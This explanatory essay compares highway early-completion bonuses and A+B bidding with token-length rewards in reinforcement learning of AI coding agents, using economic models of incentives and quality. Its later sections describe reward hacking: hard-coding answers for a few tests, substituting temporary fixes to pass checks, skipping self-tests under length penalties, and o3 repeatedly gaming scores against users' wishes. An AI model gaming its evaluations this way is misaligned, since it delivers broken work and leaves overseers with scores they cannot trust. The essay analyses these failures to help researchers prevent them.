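# Rewarding speed and efficiency in AI agents: lessons from early-completion bonuses in highway construction

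## How road agencies pay for speed and how AI agents are trained

A time incentive is a term in a construction contract that pays the contractor for finishing earlier or charges for finishing later. American road agencies have used such terms on busy highways for decades and have records of what happened to cost, quality and safety. Developers of AI agents (models that use tools such as a code editor or a terminal to carry out tasks in many steps) now do something similar when they train agents with rewards that favour short answers and short running times. In both cases, speed is easier to measure than the quality of the work.

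### The ramp at the MacArthur Maze

Early on 29 April 2007, a tanker truck carrying 8,600 gallons of gasoline overturned and burned in the MacArthur Maze, the interchange at the Oakland end of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. The heat softened the steel of the ramp from I-80 to eastbound I-580, and two spans fell onto the connector below. Caltrans, California's transportation department, reopened the lower road in about a week. For the upper one, it tied the contractor's pay to the completion date. According to *Maze Mess* (2007), a running bulletin from MTC, the Bay Area's transportation commission, the contractor would earn $200,000 for each day it finished before 27 June, up to $5 million, and pay a penalty of $200,000 for each day it finished after that date.

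C.C. Myers Inc., a California bridge builder, won with a bid of $867,075, far less than the job would cost. Hartzell (2007), in *Finished Calif. Freeway Nets Large Bonus*, puts the state's estimate at $5.2 million and the firm's costs at about $2.6 million. The bid only made sense with the bonus, and if the firm earned the full amount, about 85% of its payment would depend on the opening date. The firm signed on 7 May and opened the ramp 17 days later, on the evening of 24 May. Caltrans had estimated 50 days. Caltrans officials confirmed the full $5 million the next day, according to ENR's *$5 Mil Bonus for Contractor in Bay Area Bridge Repair*. The bonus reached its cap at 25 days early, so the last week or so of time saved earned the firm nothing extra.

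*Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Bajari and Lewis, 2009) reports three reasons Myers gave in an interview for the time saved: a steel fabricator who worked with him to make the girders quickly, a plan that let crews start before all the materials had arrived, and 12-hour shifts. His finance chief told Hartzell that the firm worked around the clock only for special operations, such as setting the girders and pouring the deck. The clearest example of overlapping work is the bent cap, the 120-ton concrete beam that sits across the columns and carries the girders. Pouring it in place would have meant repairing the columns first and then waiting for the concrete to harden. Myers instead had another company cast it 60 miles away while his crew repaired the columns, according to a magazine story in Myers & Sons' *Popular Mechanics Revisits Maze Rebuild*. For the deck, he bought concrete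 that hardens in a week; an ordinary mix takes about 28 days but can cost a quarter as much.

Caltrans, the customer, was responsible for a good part of the time saved, though. It gave its own engineers 24 hours to answer each submittal from the contractor, a step that normally takes several days to several weeks. *Quick Response* (Franklin, Wahbeh and colleagues, 2007), written by engineers who worked on the job, describes other choices that saved time. The designers thickened the central plate of each girder, which reduced the number of stiffeners and the amount of welding. Caltrans kept inspectors at the fabricator's shop day and night, and it used a new procedure for accepting material with minor deviations when an engineer judged it fit for purpose. The bonus did not prompt these measures, so it would be a mistake to credit it with all 33 days. The 50-day estimate may also have been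 too generous. A second firm bid only $1.1 million, which suggests that it, like Myers, expected to finish sooner.

On 14 May, when the first pair of girders was already on a truck in Arizona, an inspector with an ultrasound scanner found a flaw inside a weld. It was the second flaw in that weld, and a third would have triggered a review lasting days. The shop superintendent cut the weld out and redid it himself, the new one passed, and the girders left. A hidden defect is a fault in finished work that the acceptance checks do not reveal, and this flaw could have become one if the inspector had relied on his eyes.

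There is some dispute about whether the ramp as a whole was sound. A year later Abolhassan Astaneh, a civil engineering professor at Berkeley, argued that Caltrans had overpaid for a substandard repair. In East Bay Express' *Cal Prof Says Caltrans Blew MacArthur Maze Rebuild*, he claims that replacing the support beams instead of repairing them would have made the structure much sounder and added only four days. Caltrans declined to comment. His estimate makes it less likely that the bonus forced the choice, because the firm would still have finished in 21 days, and it could collect the full $5 million at 25. But the firm had to decide early, before anyone knew there would be days to spare. Replacing the damaged columns could have taken weeks, according to the magazine story, so the opening date doesn't settle the argument either way.

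### Why agencies pay, and in what forms

Roadworks delay drivers, but under an ordinary contract the builder pays almost nothing for that delay. Bajari and Lewis give the example of US 101, which carries over 175,000 commuters a day through Silicon Valley. If roadworks delay each commuter by half an hour each way, together they lose 175,000 hours a day, worth $1.75 million at $10 an hour. Standard California contracts of the period charged contractors at most $40,000 for each day they finished late and paid no bonus for finishing early. Under those terms, a contractor has reason to meet the deadline but not to beat it, unless a faster job is cheaper.

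A bonus can have an effect even when it is smaller than the drivers' loss. When a tanker fire wrecked an interstate bridge in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2002, the state estimated the cost to road users at $90,000 a day and offered the builder $25,000 for each day it finished early. Bergeron (2006), in *Helping Roadway Contractors Fulfill Public Expectations*, reports that the new bridge took 37 of the 90 days allowed and earned the builder a bonus of $1,325,000. If the work would otherwise have taken the full 90 days, the early finish saved drivers about $4.8 million, based on the state's daily estimate.

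For a long time, federal money could not be used for such bonuses. The Federal Highway Administration's technical advisory *Incentive/Disincentive (I/D) for Early Completion* (1989) traces the ban to a 1927 reading of a statute that limited the government's share to the value of labour and materials. The agency dropped the ban in 1984, after trials convinced it that the bonuses were cost-effective. Pressure to shorten roadworks has grown since. In *Time-Related Incentive and Disincentive Provisions in Highway Construction Contracts*, Fick, Cackler and colleagues (2010) set out to learn, among other things, how such provisions affect the quality of the finished project.

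The contracts come in a few standard forms:

- An incentive/disincentive (I/D) provision pays a bonus for each day that critical work finishes ahead of a set date and charges for each day it runs over, usually with a cap on the bonus. The ramp contract was of this kind.
- In A+B bidding, contractors name their own number of days, and the agency picks the lowest total of price (A) plus promised days multiplied by a daily rate (B).
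- A no-excuse bonus is a payment for finishing by a date that nothing short of a natural catastrophe can move. Bad weather and late utility work become the contractor's problem.
- Lane rental is a fee that the contractor pays for the time it keeps a lane closed, so it rewards short closures even on a job whose final date stays the same.

I/D provisions are the most widespread. National Academies Press' *Alternative Contracting and Construction Strategies*, a chapter in a guide to managing work zones, reports that at least 46 states have used them, compared with 29 for A+B bidding and about 13 for no-excuse bonuses. Most of these contracts seem more modest than the one at the Maze. FHWA advises against routine use and recommends a cap of 5 percent of the contract amount, while Caltrans's cap was nearly six times the winning bid. California has offered other large bonuses. Associated Press'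 *Local Contractor Earns $8M Bonus for Finishing Job Early* (2020) describes a San Francisco overpass project on which the state offered $1 million a day for finishing early, and the builder finished in nine of the 18 days allowed.

### How an agent learns from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training updates the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists the parts of such a task: a fixed starting state, a finished state known to be reachable, and a verifier, the tests or grader that decide whether an attempt succeeded. The verifier must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished state.

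Public code repositories supply programming tasks in bulk. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how task builders find a bug report and the change that fixed the bug, then restore the code to a point before the fix. They give the agent the report and keep a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Those tests, which the agent is not supposed to see, become the verifier.

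A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The agent reads files, edits them, runs commands, looks at the results and stops. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which trains agents to repair software with a visual interface, has the model make several rollouts of the same task, each in a fresh workspace. The verifier copies the permitted edits onto a clean version of the code, rebuilds the program and runs the tests to produce a number, called the reward. The reward is zero if the program fails to compile or misses even one requirement.

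The update depends on how each rollout did relative to the others. In the usual version of this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), rollout $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the rollouts of that one task. Say the model makes four, and two pass. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. The update then makes the steps in the two passing rollouts more probable and the steps in the other two less so. After that the new version of the model goes back to make more rollouts. The scale is large: Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes a statement from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, that its training requires hundreds of thousands of coding environments running at once.

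If all four rollouts pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if one rollout went straight to the fault and another searched haphazardly for fifty steps before finding it. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by having the model compare its own attempts and adding a small reward for those that show better debugging. A deduction for length would also break the tie, but it would favor the shorter attempt whether or not it was the better one.

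Developers have practical reasons to want such a deduction. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and tokens are the usual measure of its effort and cost. Using more of them means a larger computing bill and a longer wait, which matters most when a person is working with the agent. AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, a write-up of a talk by Lee Robinson of Cursor, opens with the question of whether an agent can be quick enough to work alongside a developer and still be smart enough for real software engineering. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor rewarded its Composer 2.5 model for brevity and elegance as well as success, and that the model rivals OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding for less money.

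The comparison with road contracts is limited because a contractor reads the terms, calculates the likely payment and decides how to work before construction starts, whereas an agent may have no information about its reward during a rollout. The reward is applied afterwards, through the training update, and over many thousands of rollouts it favours whatever habits happened to score well.

### What the clock and the tests leave out

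Speed is easy to measure in both fields. Caltrans knew which evening the ramp opened, and an AI developer knows how many tokens a rollout used. Quality is harder to measure, and road agencies and AI developers measure only part of it. Bajari and Lewis note that the project engineer on a California highway job makes random checks on materials. At the Maze, Caltrans took samples from each pour of the deck and crushed them in a laboratory to measure their strength, but a sample's strength is weak evidence of how a deck will wear over twenty years.

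Tests do the same job for a coding agent and have the same gap. According to *Coding or Cheating?*, passing them only approximates a correct fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds that test-based rewards look only at the final state of the code and ignore how the agent got there. Some faults appear only when somebody builds on the work, and a verifier for a single task has no later step at which to check for them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) therefore gives an agent a series of changes to make to the same code. Most of its verifiers re-test behaviour from earlier steps, so the agent generally cannot pass one step by breaking an earlier one.

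Reward hacking is obtaining a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, if an agent is asked to repair a date converter and the tests try only three dates, code that gives the right answers for those dates and wrong answers for all others will pass. Training then reinforces that trick just as it would a real repair. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacks into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring rule is wrong, and the developer has to change what earns reward. In the second, the rule may be reasonable but the environment has a flaw, such as test files that the agent can edit, and the developer has to fix the flaw.

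The cases most like a hastily built road are those in which the agent passes the tests without tampering with them. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which studies agents that repair failing computer systems, counts it as an exploit when an agent deliberately substitutes a temporary recovery for a durable fix in order to pass the checks. The system is running when the verifier checks it, so the classification depends on what the agent was trying to do. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, judges this after the rollout using a written rubric.

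## Setting the price of a day in road contracts

In A+B bidding, the agency converts each contractor's promised days into dollars at a daily rate, called the user cost. The contract also sets a daily charge for finishing late and sometimes a daily bonus for finishing early, and the three rates have to be consistent with each other. In some of California's first A+B contracts they weren't, and contractors promised to finish in one day.

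### The score and the payment

Bajari and Lewis describe a bid as a price $b$ and a number of days $d_B$. With a user cost of $c_U$ per day, the bid's score is

$$s = b + c_U d_B$$

and the lowest score wins. Say the user cost is $20,000. A firm that asks for $11 million and 120 days scores $13.4 million. A rival that asks for $10 million and 200 days scores $14 million and loses, although it is a million dollars cheaper. The state pays the winner $11 million, because the other $2.4 million exists only for comparing bids.

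The winner then decides how many days, $d_T$, it will actually take. If the early bonus is $c_I$ per day, the late charge is $c_D$ per day, and building the road in $d_T$ days costs the firm $C(d_T)$, its profit is

$$\pi = b + c_I \max(d_B - d_T, 0) - c_D \max(d_T - d_B, 0) - C(d_T)$$

Suppose the firm means to finish on the day it promises, and thinks that a score of $13.4 million will win. Each day it takes off its bid lets it raise its price by $20,000 without changing the score. If saving a day costs it $15,000, it promises the shorter time and keeps the other $5,000. If saving the next day would cost $25,000, it stops. The best bid is therefore the one at which saving one more day costs exactly the user cost:

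$$-C'(d_B) = c_U$$

When the agency sets the user cost equal to what a day of roadworks costs drivers, the firm treats the drivers' loss as its own. An ordinary contract, with one deadline for every bidder, can't give the firm this incentive. Bajari and Lewis compare the ordinary contract to a quota and A+B bidding to a tax on each day.

### The one-day bids

The argument assumes that the firm means to keep its promise, and whether it does depends on the late charge. Caltrans set the late charge below the user cost in some of its early A+B contracts, and Bajari and Lewis report that the contractors bid a completion time of just one day.

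Suppose the late charge in the example is $10,000 a day, while each day still counts for $20,000 in the score. The firm that needs 120 days now promises to finish in one. The time part of its score drops from $2.4 million to $20,000, so it can raise its price to $13.38 million and still score $13.4 million. It then takes its 120 days anyway and pays $1.19 million for the 119 late ones. That leaves it with $12.19 million instead of $11 million for building the same road on the same schedule.

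The firm probably wouldn't keep to the same schedule, either. After a one-day bid, each further day costs it only $10,000, so it has reason to slow down until saving a day costs no more than that. The $1.19 million also gives it an advantage over rivals who bid honestly. If every firm bids this way, competition should return much of the money to the state, but the state still gets only half the time incentive it intended and no usable completion date.

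According to Caltrans' *Delegation of Authority for Use of A+B Bidding and Incentive/Disincentive (I/D) Provisions* (2000), a memo to its district directors, the scoring rate should not exceed the late charge, since otherwise a firm might find it cheaper to pay the charge than to plan to finish on time. The firm would not have to break a rule to do this. In AI training, the same behaviour would count as reward hacking through a faulty scoring rule. Caltrans' *Guidelines for Use of A+B Bidding Provisions* (2002) used a single "Cost per Day" for both the scoring rate and the late charge.

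The early bonus has to stay below the user cost for the opposite reason. If the bonus were $30,000 a day, the 120-day firm could promise 200 days and cut its price to $9.4 million to keep the same score. It could then finish in 120 days and collect $2.4 million in bonuses, for a total of $11.8 million. The standard contract terms in the 2002 guidelines avoided this by offering no early bonus.

The guidelines left a smaller gap. A late contractor owes the full Cost per Day only while the remaining work requires closing lanes or shoulders on the main highway. After that, it owes a lower charge that covers the state's engineering and office costs. Caltrans expected contractors to open the main road first and finish the rest later, which suits drivers reasonably well. But the late charge for that remaining work is again lower than the scoring rate, so a firm can gain by promising fewer days than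 the whole job needs.

Setting the two rates equal also works less well when a firm is unsure how long the job will take. Dropping a day from its bid lets the firm charge $20,000 more for certain. It loses the full $20,000 only if the job runs late, and loses just the smaller bonus if the job finishes early. The firm therefore gains on average by dropping the day, and the same reasoning applies to each further day. Bajari and Lewis (2008), in *Auction Design and Ex-Post Incentives in Procurement Contracts*, show that the best bid is then zero days. In the 29 A+B contracts they studied in Minnesota, contractors did promise fewer days where there was no early bonus, but their bids stayed well above zero, most likely because they feared that the state would reject such a low bid as irregular.

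So the repair seems to rely partly on someone checking the bids. California later made the checks explicit. Caltrans' *Policy & Guidelines for use of Cost + Time Bidding Provisions* (2013) requires an independent analysis of the schedule when the low bid has less than 70% of the engineer's estimated days, and a hearing when it has less than 60%. Districts may also set a minimum number of days.

Another option is to make all three rates equal. A firm then earns the same whatever number of days it promises, so it has no reason to misstate it. Bajari and Lewis suggest this may work best in practice. *Contractors' and agency decisions and policy implications in A+B bidding* (Gupta, Snir and Chen, 2015) also recommends it, with no cap on the bonus. But the agency then learns little from the promise. In Minnesota, contractors with equal rates tended to bid plenty of days, finish well ahead of schedule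 and collect the bonuses. An agency that has to plan detours and a budget may prefer rates that give the firm some reason to keep to its promised date.

### What California paid and what drivers gained

The main evidence on results comes from contracts that Caltrans awarded between 2003 and 2008, when it set the late charge equal to the user cost. Bajari and Lewis focus on five districts that regularly used A+B bidding, which awarded 79 A+B contracts and 603 standard ones. The winning A+B bidders promised to finish in 59.5% of the engineer's estimated days on average. Under the 2013 rules, the average winner would have faced a hearing. Bajari and Lewis estimate that the time saved was worth about $6.5 million per contract to drivers.

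The state paid more for the faster work, with winning bids 7 to 11% higher under A+B, or roughly $1.2 million to $1.8 million per contract. This estimate comes from comparing 66 A+B contracts with 95 standard contracts that had met the size rules for A+B bidding, adjusting for the engineer's cost estimate, the type of work, the district and the year. Comparing average prices alone would have been misleading because the A+B jobs were about four times as large. Pairing each A+B contract with its closest standard match gave somewhat larger and less precise estimates, up to $2.1 million.

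Whether this was a good deal depends on what finishing a day earlier is worth to drivers. The study assumed that traffic slows from 55 to 35 miles per hour over the length of the works, up to five miles, so nobody loses much more than three minutes per trip. It valued an hour at $12 for a car and $28 for a truck, and left out time spent in queues. Even so, its estimate of the average loss was $51,000 a day, more than three times the average user cost in the contracts. If the true loss were a third of that estimate, drivers would have gained a little over $2 million per contract, which barely covers the higher bids.

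The paper gives no firm explanation for the difference, but Caltrans's low rates are weak evidence against its estimate. The 2002 guidelines limited the traffic part of the rate to 0.1% of the estimated construction cost, so a delay cost of $18,000 a day on a $15 million job counted as $15,000. The San Francisco Bay Area district, the heaviest user of A+B bidding, told the researchers that it typically didn't base the rate on traffic but used the state's standard formula for late charges, which starts from the size and length of the job.

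Among 40 completed A+B contracts in the comparison group, firms promised an average of 158 days and used an average of 158, and only one contract finished late. Individual contracts varied considerably, though. In *Uncertainty in Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, Gao, Zhang and Zhao also used California contracts and found that more than two-thirds finished earlier or later than the firm had bid. They argue that a fixed promise is inefficient when conditions change during the work, because the firm has too little reason to speed up after good luck. In their simulations, a lane rental fee equal to the drivers' daily loss lowers the combined cost of construction and delay by 43%, although construction itself becomes more expensive.

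The engineer's estimate is also a slightly generous baseline. Standard contracts in the comparison group used 178 of their 194 allowed days, so some of the 40% reduction would have happened anyway. In the journal version of their paper, Bajari and Lewis estimate the effect at 30 to 40% faster completion. They could judge the quality of the finished roads only indirectly, from the deductions Caltrans made for contract violations.

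### Why each further day costs more

Oklahoma set lower daily rates than California, so it got smaller time savings. *Understanding A+B Bidding Patterns and Policy Implications for ODOT Project Lettings* (Kosmopoulou and Zhou, 2014) studied 127 A+B projects from 2004 to 2011. The winners promised to finish in 81.5% of the planned days, and their bids were only 1.3 to 1.9% higher than those on comparable standard projects, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kosmopoulou and Zhou explain that the savings were smaller than in California because each further cut in time costs more, and going from 100% of the schedule to 80% is much cheaper than going from 80% to 60%.

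Winning bids may understate what Oklahoma paid, however. Completed A+B projects cost 6.2% more than their winning bids, compared with 0.1% more for standard projects. The A+B projects were also larger and more complicated, which could account for some of the overrun. A survey by the same authors found eight states with a late charge below the user cost. In any of those states that also uses that user cost to score bids, a contractor can still profit from promising too few days.

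Bajari and Lewis estimated how steeply the cost rises from the bids themselves. If a firm shortens its bid until one more day would cost the user cost, then each bid reveals what the last saved day cost that firm. Caltrans districts set different rates on similar jobs, and so the authors could see how many days contractors offered at different prices. They assumed that the cost of saving one more day grows as a power $\alpha$ of the number of days already saved:

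$$\text{cost of the next day} \propto (\text{days saved})^{\alpha}$$

Their estimate of $\alpha$ is about 3, so doubling the user cost increases the time saved by only about a quarter. Suppose the firm in the example could build the road in 200 days and saves 80 of them at a user cost of $20,000 a day. With $\alpha = 3$, a user cost of $2,500 a day would be enough to save 40. Saving the first 40 days would cost the firm about $25,000 extra, and saving the next 40 would cost it about $375,000 more.

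This fits how construction works. Contractors usually leave about 5% of the schedule as slack, and giving that up costs little. Saving more time requires larger crews, overtime and rush orders. The exact power is uncertain, since the standard error allows values from below 2 to above 10. The estimate also requires assuming that districts didn't set their rates according to how hard a job was to speed up.

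If the first days saved are cheap, an agency can get most of the benefit by offering a small incentive on many contracts instead of a large one on a few. In Bajari and Lewis's working paper, Caltrans's actual policy produced a gain to drivers, after subtracting contractors' extra costs, of $359 million, or 6.8% of the value of all the contracts. In a simulation of A+B bidding on every contract, the gain was $1.52 billion (29%) when the user cost equaled drivers' full loss. When the user cost was a tenth of that loss, the gain was still $1.2 billion, and contractors spent less in total on acceleration than under the actual policy. The journal version gives a smaller gain from moving every contract to A+B bidding, $1.14 billion or nearly 22%.

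## Why a reward for speed can draw effort away from quality

Contractors can finish sooner by using larger crews, overtime and rush orders, and they include the cost in their bids. They can also finish sooner by taking less care, which may go unnoticed until the road wears out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom asked how an employer should pay for a job with several parts when it can measure only some of them. In their example, teachers paid by their students' test scores may work harder at the basic skills on the test and drop creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

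### The multitask model

On a road job, let $t_1$ be the effort a contractor puts into speed and $t_2$ the effort it puts into careful work. Together they are worth $B(t_1, t_2)$ to the agency and cost the contractor $C(t_1, t_2)$. The agency can observe only the speed, which also depends on luck, such as the weather. The agency pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of speed.

The contractor adds effort of each kind until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which is $\alpha$ for speed and nothing for care. That doesn't mean it takes no care at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of good work without extra pay, and the danger is that a bonus for something else will draw them away from it. The best bonus is

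$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

The subscripts stand for derivatives, so $B_1$ is the value of one more unit of speed and $B_2$ is the value of one more unit of care. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of care lost for each unit of speed gained. The denominator accounts for luck, because a contractor that dislikes risk (high $r$) wants extra pay when its income depends on the weather (high $\sigma^2$).

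In an example where luck plays no part, the denominator is 1. Each unit of speed saves drivers one day, worth $20,000, but takes away half a unit of care, and a full unit of care is worth $30,000 in longer road life. The best bonus is then $20,000 minus the $15,000 of lost road life, or $5,000 a day. If a unit of care is worth $40,000, the best bonus is zero. Above that, the formula gives a negative number, but a contractor can always slow down without effort, so the agency does best to pay nothing for speed.

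In A+B bidding, setting the user cost equal to drivers' full loss is right only if the agency can enforce quality by other means or if working faster doesn't reduce quality.

### When speed and care go together

Whether a bonus does harm depends on the sign of $C_{12}$. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the usual definitions, under which two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if effort on one lowers that cost. With complements, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best bonus goes up. If each unit of speed in the example brought half a unit of extra care, the agency should pay $35,000 a day, which is more than the drivers' loss.

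Better planning can work this way. A foreman who settles the order of the concrete pours in advance saves days, and his crew is less likely to have to rush a pour because a truck came late. The thicker girder plates at the MacArthur Maze saved welding time and also left fewer welds that could be faulty. Most jobs probably contain both kinds of saving. The first days saved may come from cutting slack and planning better, and the last ones from haste. If so, a small bonus does less harm to quality per day saved than a large one.

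Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the model to building contracts. They note that commercial contracts often include terms for timely completion, while home remodelling contracts seldom do, even though delays can be miserable for the homeowner. They attribute this to commercial buildings being more standardised, which lets the buyer specify and check quality. A homeowner can't easily measure attention to detail or helpful advice. In their proof, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours without extra pay and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between speed and quality. Any bonus for speed, however small, then draws all of the contractor's attention to speed, which makes the job worthless.

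Real contractors surely don't respond that sharply. The paper also gives a simpler explanation: homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void any deadline. Still, the prediction is useful for roads, because it implies that an agency should pay more for speed on work it can test well. The model also supports splitting the job, with one person responsible for the parts that are easy to measure and another for the rest, so that a bonus for the first person doesn't pull the second away from careful work.

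### Quality that the contract cannot describe

In the multitask model, attention is limited, so giving more of it to speed leaves less for care. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, studied a more direct problem, in which cutting costs itself lowers quality. Their main example is a private prison that hires cheaper guards, which its contract is too vague to rule out.

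In their model, effort $e$ put into saving money lowers the contractor's costs by $c(e)$ and lowers quality by $b(e)$, both in dollars. The contractor stops when one more dollar of effort saves exactly one dollar:

$$c'(e) = 1$$

The public would want it to stop earlier, when the saving minus the damage equals one dollar:

$$c'(e) - b'(e) = 1$$

A contractor with an idea for improving quality has to negotiate with the government for extra payment. In the model it keeps half the gain, so it also puts too little effort into improvements. A government employee has weaker incentives to save money and to improve the service. Hart and colleagues therefore conclude that contracting out always costs less than using employees, but that quality can be higher or lower.

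A time bonus can make the first problem worse. Suppose a contractor can open a road one day sooner by letting the concrete harden for less time. It spends $10,000 on overtime and earns a $20,000 bonus, which equals what a day's delay costs drivers. The state later spends an extra $15,000 on repairs. The contractor comes out $10,000 ahead, but the overtime and repairs cost $25,000 in total, more than the $20,000 drivers save. The contractor would make the same choice even if it had more staff or attention to spare.

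Hart and colleagues point out that competition solves the problem if buyers can judge quality and switch to another seller. But drivers don't choose who builds their road, and the agency that chooses for them may not find a fault for years.

### When skipping a check pays

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single check. It follows the economic theory of crime that Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), in which a person weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of punishment times its size. Let a check take $h$ hours, let each hour saved be worth $v$, and let $L$ be the loss if skipping it comes to light, which happens with probability $p$. A contractor that cares only about money skips the check when

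$$v h > p L \qquad\text{or}\qquad p < \frac{v h}{L}$$

If the bonus is $1,000 an hour, an eight-hour check costs $8,000 in lost bonus. If detection would mean a $100,000 loss, skipping the check is profitable whenever the chance of detection is below 8%. Doubling the bonus raises that threshold to 16%, although the check is just as useful. At the Maze, the bonus was $200,000 a day, so an eight-hour delay cost about $67,000. With the same $100,000 loss, skipping the check would have been profitable at any chance of detection below 67%. The loss from a bad weld on an interstate ramp would presumably have been far larger than $100,000.

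The chance of detection can be low even where inspectors are good. If the contractor is penalized only for faults, skipping a check leads to a penalty only when there is a fault to find. Suppose this check would find a fault on one job in 20. Then $p$ can't exceed 5%, and the contractor still gains on average by skipping the check, even if every fault is eventually found. But if each fault would cost the public $1 million, the check prevents an average of $50,000 of damage for $8,000 worth of time. Penalizing the missing check itself avoids this problem, and an audit of the records could support such a penalty.

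The size of the loss also depends on how much money the firm has. A contractor with only $50,000 left to lose will skip the check whenever the chance of detection is below 16%, however large the penalty in the contract.

The rule applies only to checks that delay completion. Crushing a concrete sample in a laboratory while the crew carries on with other work does not delay the project, so a time bonus gives the contractor no reason to skip it.

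### The same rule with tokens and reward

Suppose an AI agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the verifier, minus 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens it uses beyond those needed to write the solution. A failed rollout gets 0. Writing and running extra tests takes 8,000 tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.08. If those tests would catch any fault in time for the agent to repair it, the agent's average reward is 0.92 with the tests and $1 - p$ without them, where $p$ is the chance that the verifier finds a fault when the agent skips the tests. Skipping them gives a higher average reward when $p$ is below 8%, and doubling the penalty raises that threshold to 16%.

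A weak verifier can make skipping the extra tests more rewarding than running them. Suppose one solution in ten has a fault that the tests would catch. If the verifier finds every fault, skipping the tests earns 0.90 on average, which is less than running them earns. If the verifier finds only half of the faults, skipping earns 0.95, which is more. Training then favours an agent that skips the tests and delivers a broken solution one time in ten.

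GRPO can make the pressure much stronger than these averages suggest, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. Take a group of four rollouts, two that run the check and two that skip it. If all four pass, the rewards are 0.92, 0.92, 1 and 1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. These are as large as they would be if two rollouts failed and two passed with no length penalty. A smaller penalty would leave them unchanged. Even counting the groups where a skipped check leads to failure, the update favours skipping on average until $p$ reaches about 38%. Without the division, the break-even point returns to 8%.

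Running checks in parallel helps less with an AI agent than on a building site. An agent that runs its tests while it works on something else may lose no time, but a token penalty still applies to the tokens those tests use.

### How a trained model differs from a contractor

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function is like an incomplete contract because designers can't foresee every situation and some of what they want is hard to measure. Drawing on the multitask lesson, they argue that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than its designers could give it, since making room for other drivers is harder to reward than arriving quickly. In some cases, they say, designers should not reward an outcome at all, even though it is easy to measure.

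They also explain why the gaps are often less dangerous in a human contract. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and somebody puts a vase in her way. She walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because she might otherwise have to pay for the breakage, lose her job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. A robot that gets a reward for each box and no penalty for breaking the vase will ignore the vase.

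A road contractor has similar reasons to do work that nobody measures. Its engineers have professional standards, and a court can order it to pay for damage. These raise the expected loss from skipping a check, or keep the firm from even weighing whether to skip it. Reputation may protect quality less in public road building than in other trades, because an A+B score doesn't include past quality.

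Today's AI models have far more information about human norms than the robot in the example, but that hasn't closed the gap. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, compares people and AI agents on tests of programming and AI research. The people earned more for higher scores, yet METR knew of only one case in which a person gamed the scoring the way the agents did. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, did so repeatedly, and when asked, it often acknowledged that its plan went against what the user wanted. The people did have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally caught them doing so.

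Training on rewards seems to be part of the cause. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In each pair, the later version exploited flaws in its tasks 32% to 170% more often. Some of the earlier versions were too weak to get far in the harder tasks, so the training may have increased the models' ability to exploit flaws as well as their inclination to do so. The tasks also did not reward speed, so the result applies to training in general rather than to length penalties specifically.

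None of this requires the agent to want a high reward. As Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a trained agent need not care about reward or even think about it. Suppose an agent sometimes runs extra tests and sometimes doesn't, for no particular reason. If the rollouts without the extra tests score slightly better, the agent learns to act as if it had worked out the rule for skipping a check.

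Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use "as if" reasoning of this kind to apply the multitask model to AI agents. An aspect of quality with true value $w_i$ and reward weight $r_i$ gets the effective weight

$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. For an aspect that the evaluation misses, the first term is zero. They prove that an agent with a fixed budget of effort then spends too little on those aspects. The shortfall is smaller where the same effort improves measured and unmeasured quality together, as careful reasoning can. The paper contains no experiments, and its conclusion is not far from its assumption that agents respond to the evaluation.

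Assuming a fixed budget also ignores that a length penalty discourages effort itself. A contractor usually saves days by spending more, whereas an agent saves tokens mostly by doing less work, and unmeasured checks are among the easiest things to drop. This makes the problem worse for agents than for road construction, except where better planning shortens the work.

Habit also makes the problem worse, because an agent that has learned to skip checks may go on skipping them for a user who would gladly have waited. A contractor can recalculate when the next contract has no bonus or a stricter inspector. A contractor may also have to pay for a fault that turns up years later, whereas a rollout ordinarily gets its reward within minutes or hours, so a fault found after that doesn't affect the agent unless the developer uses it in later training.

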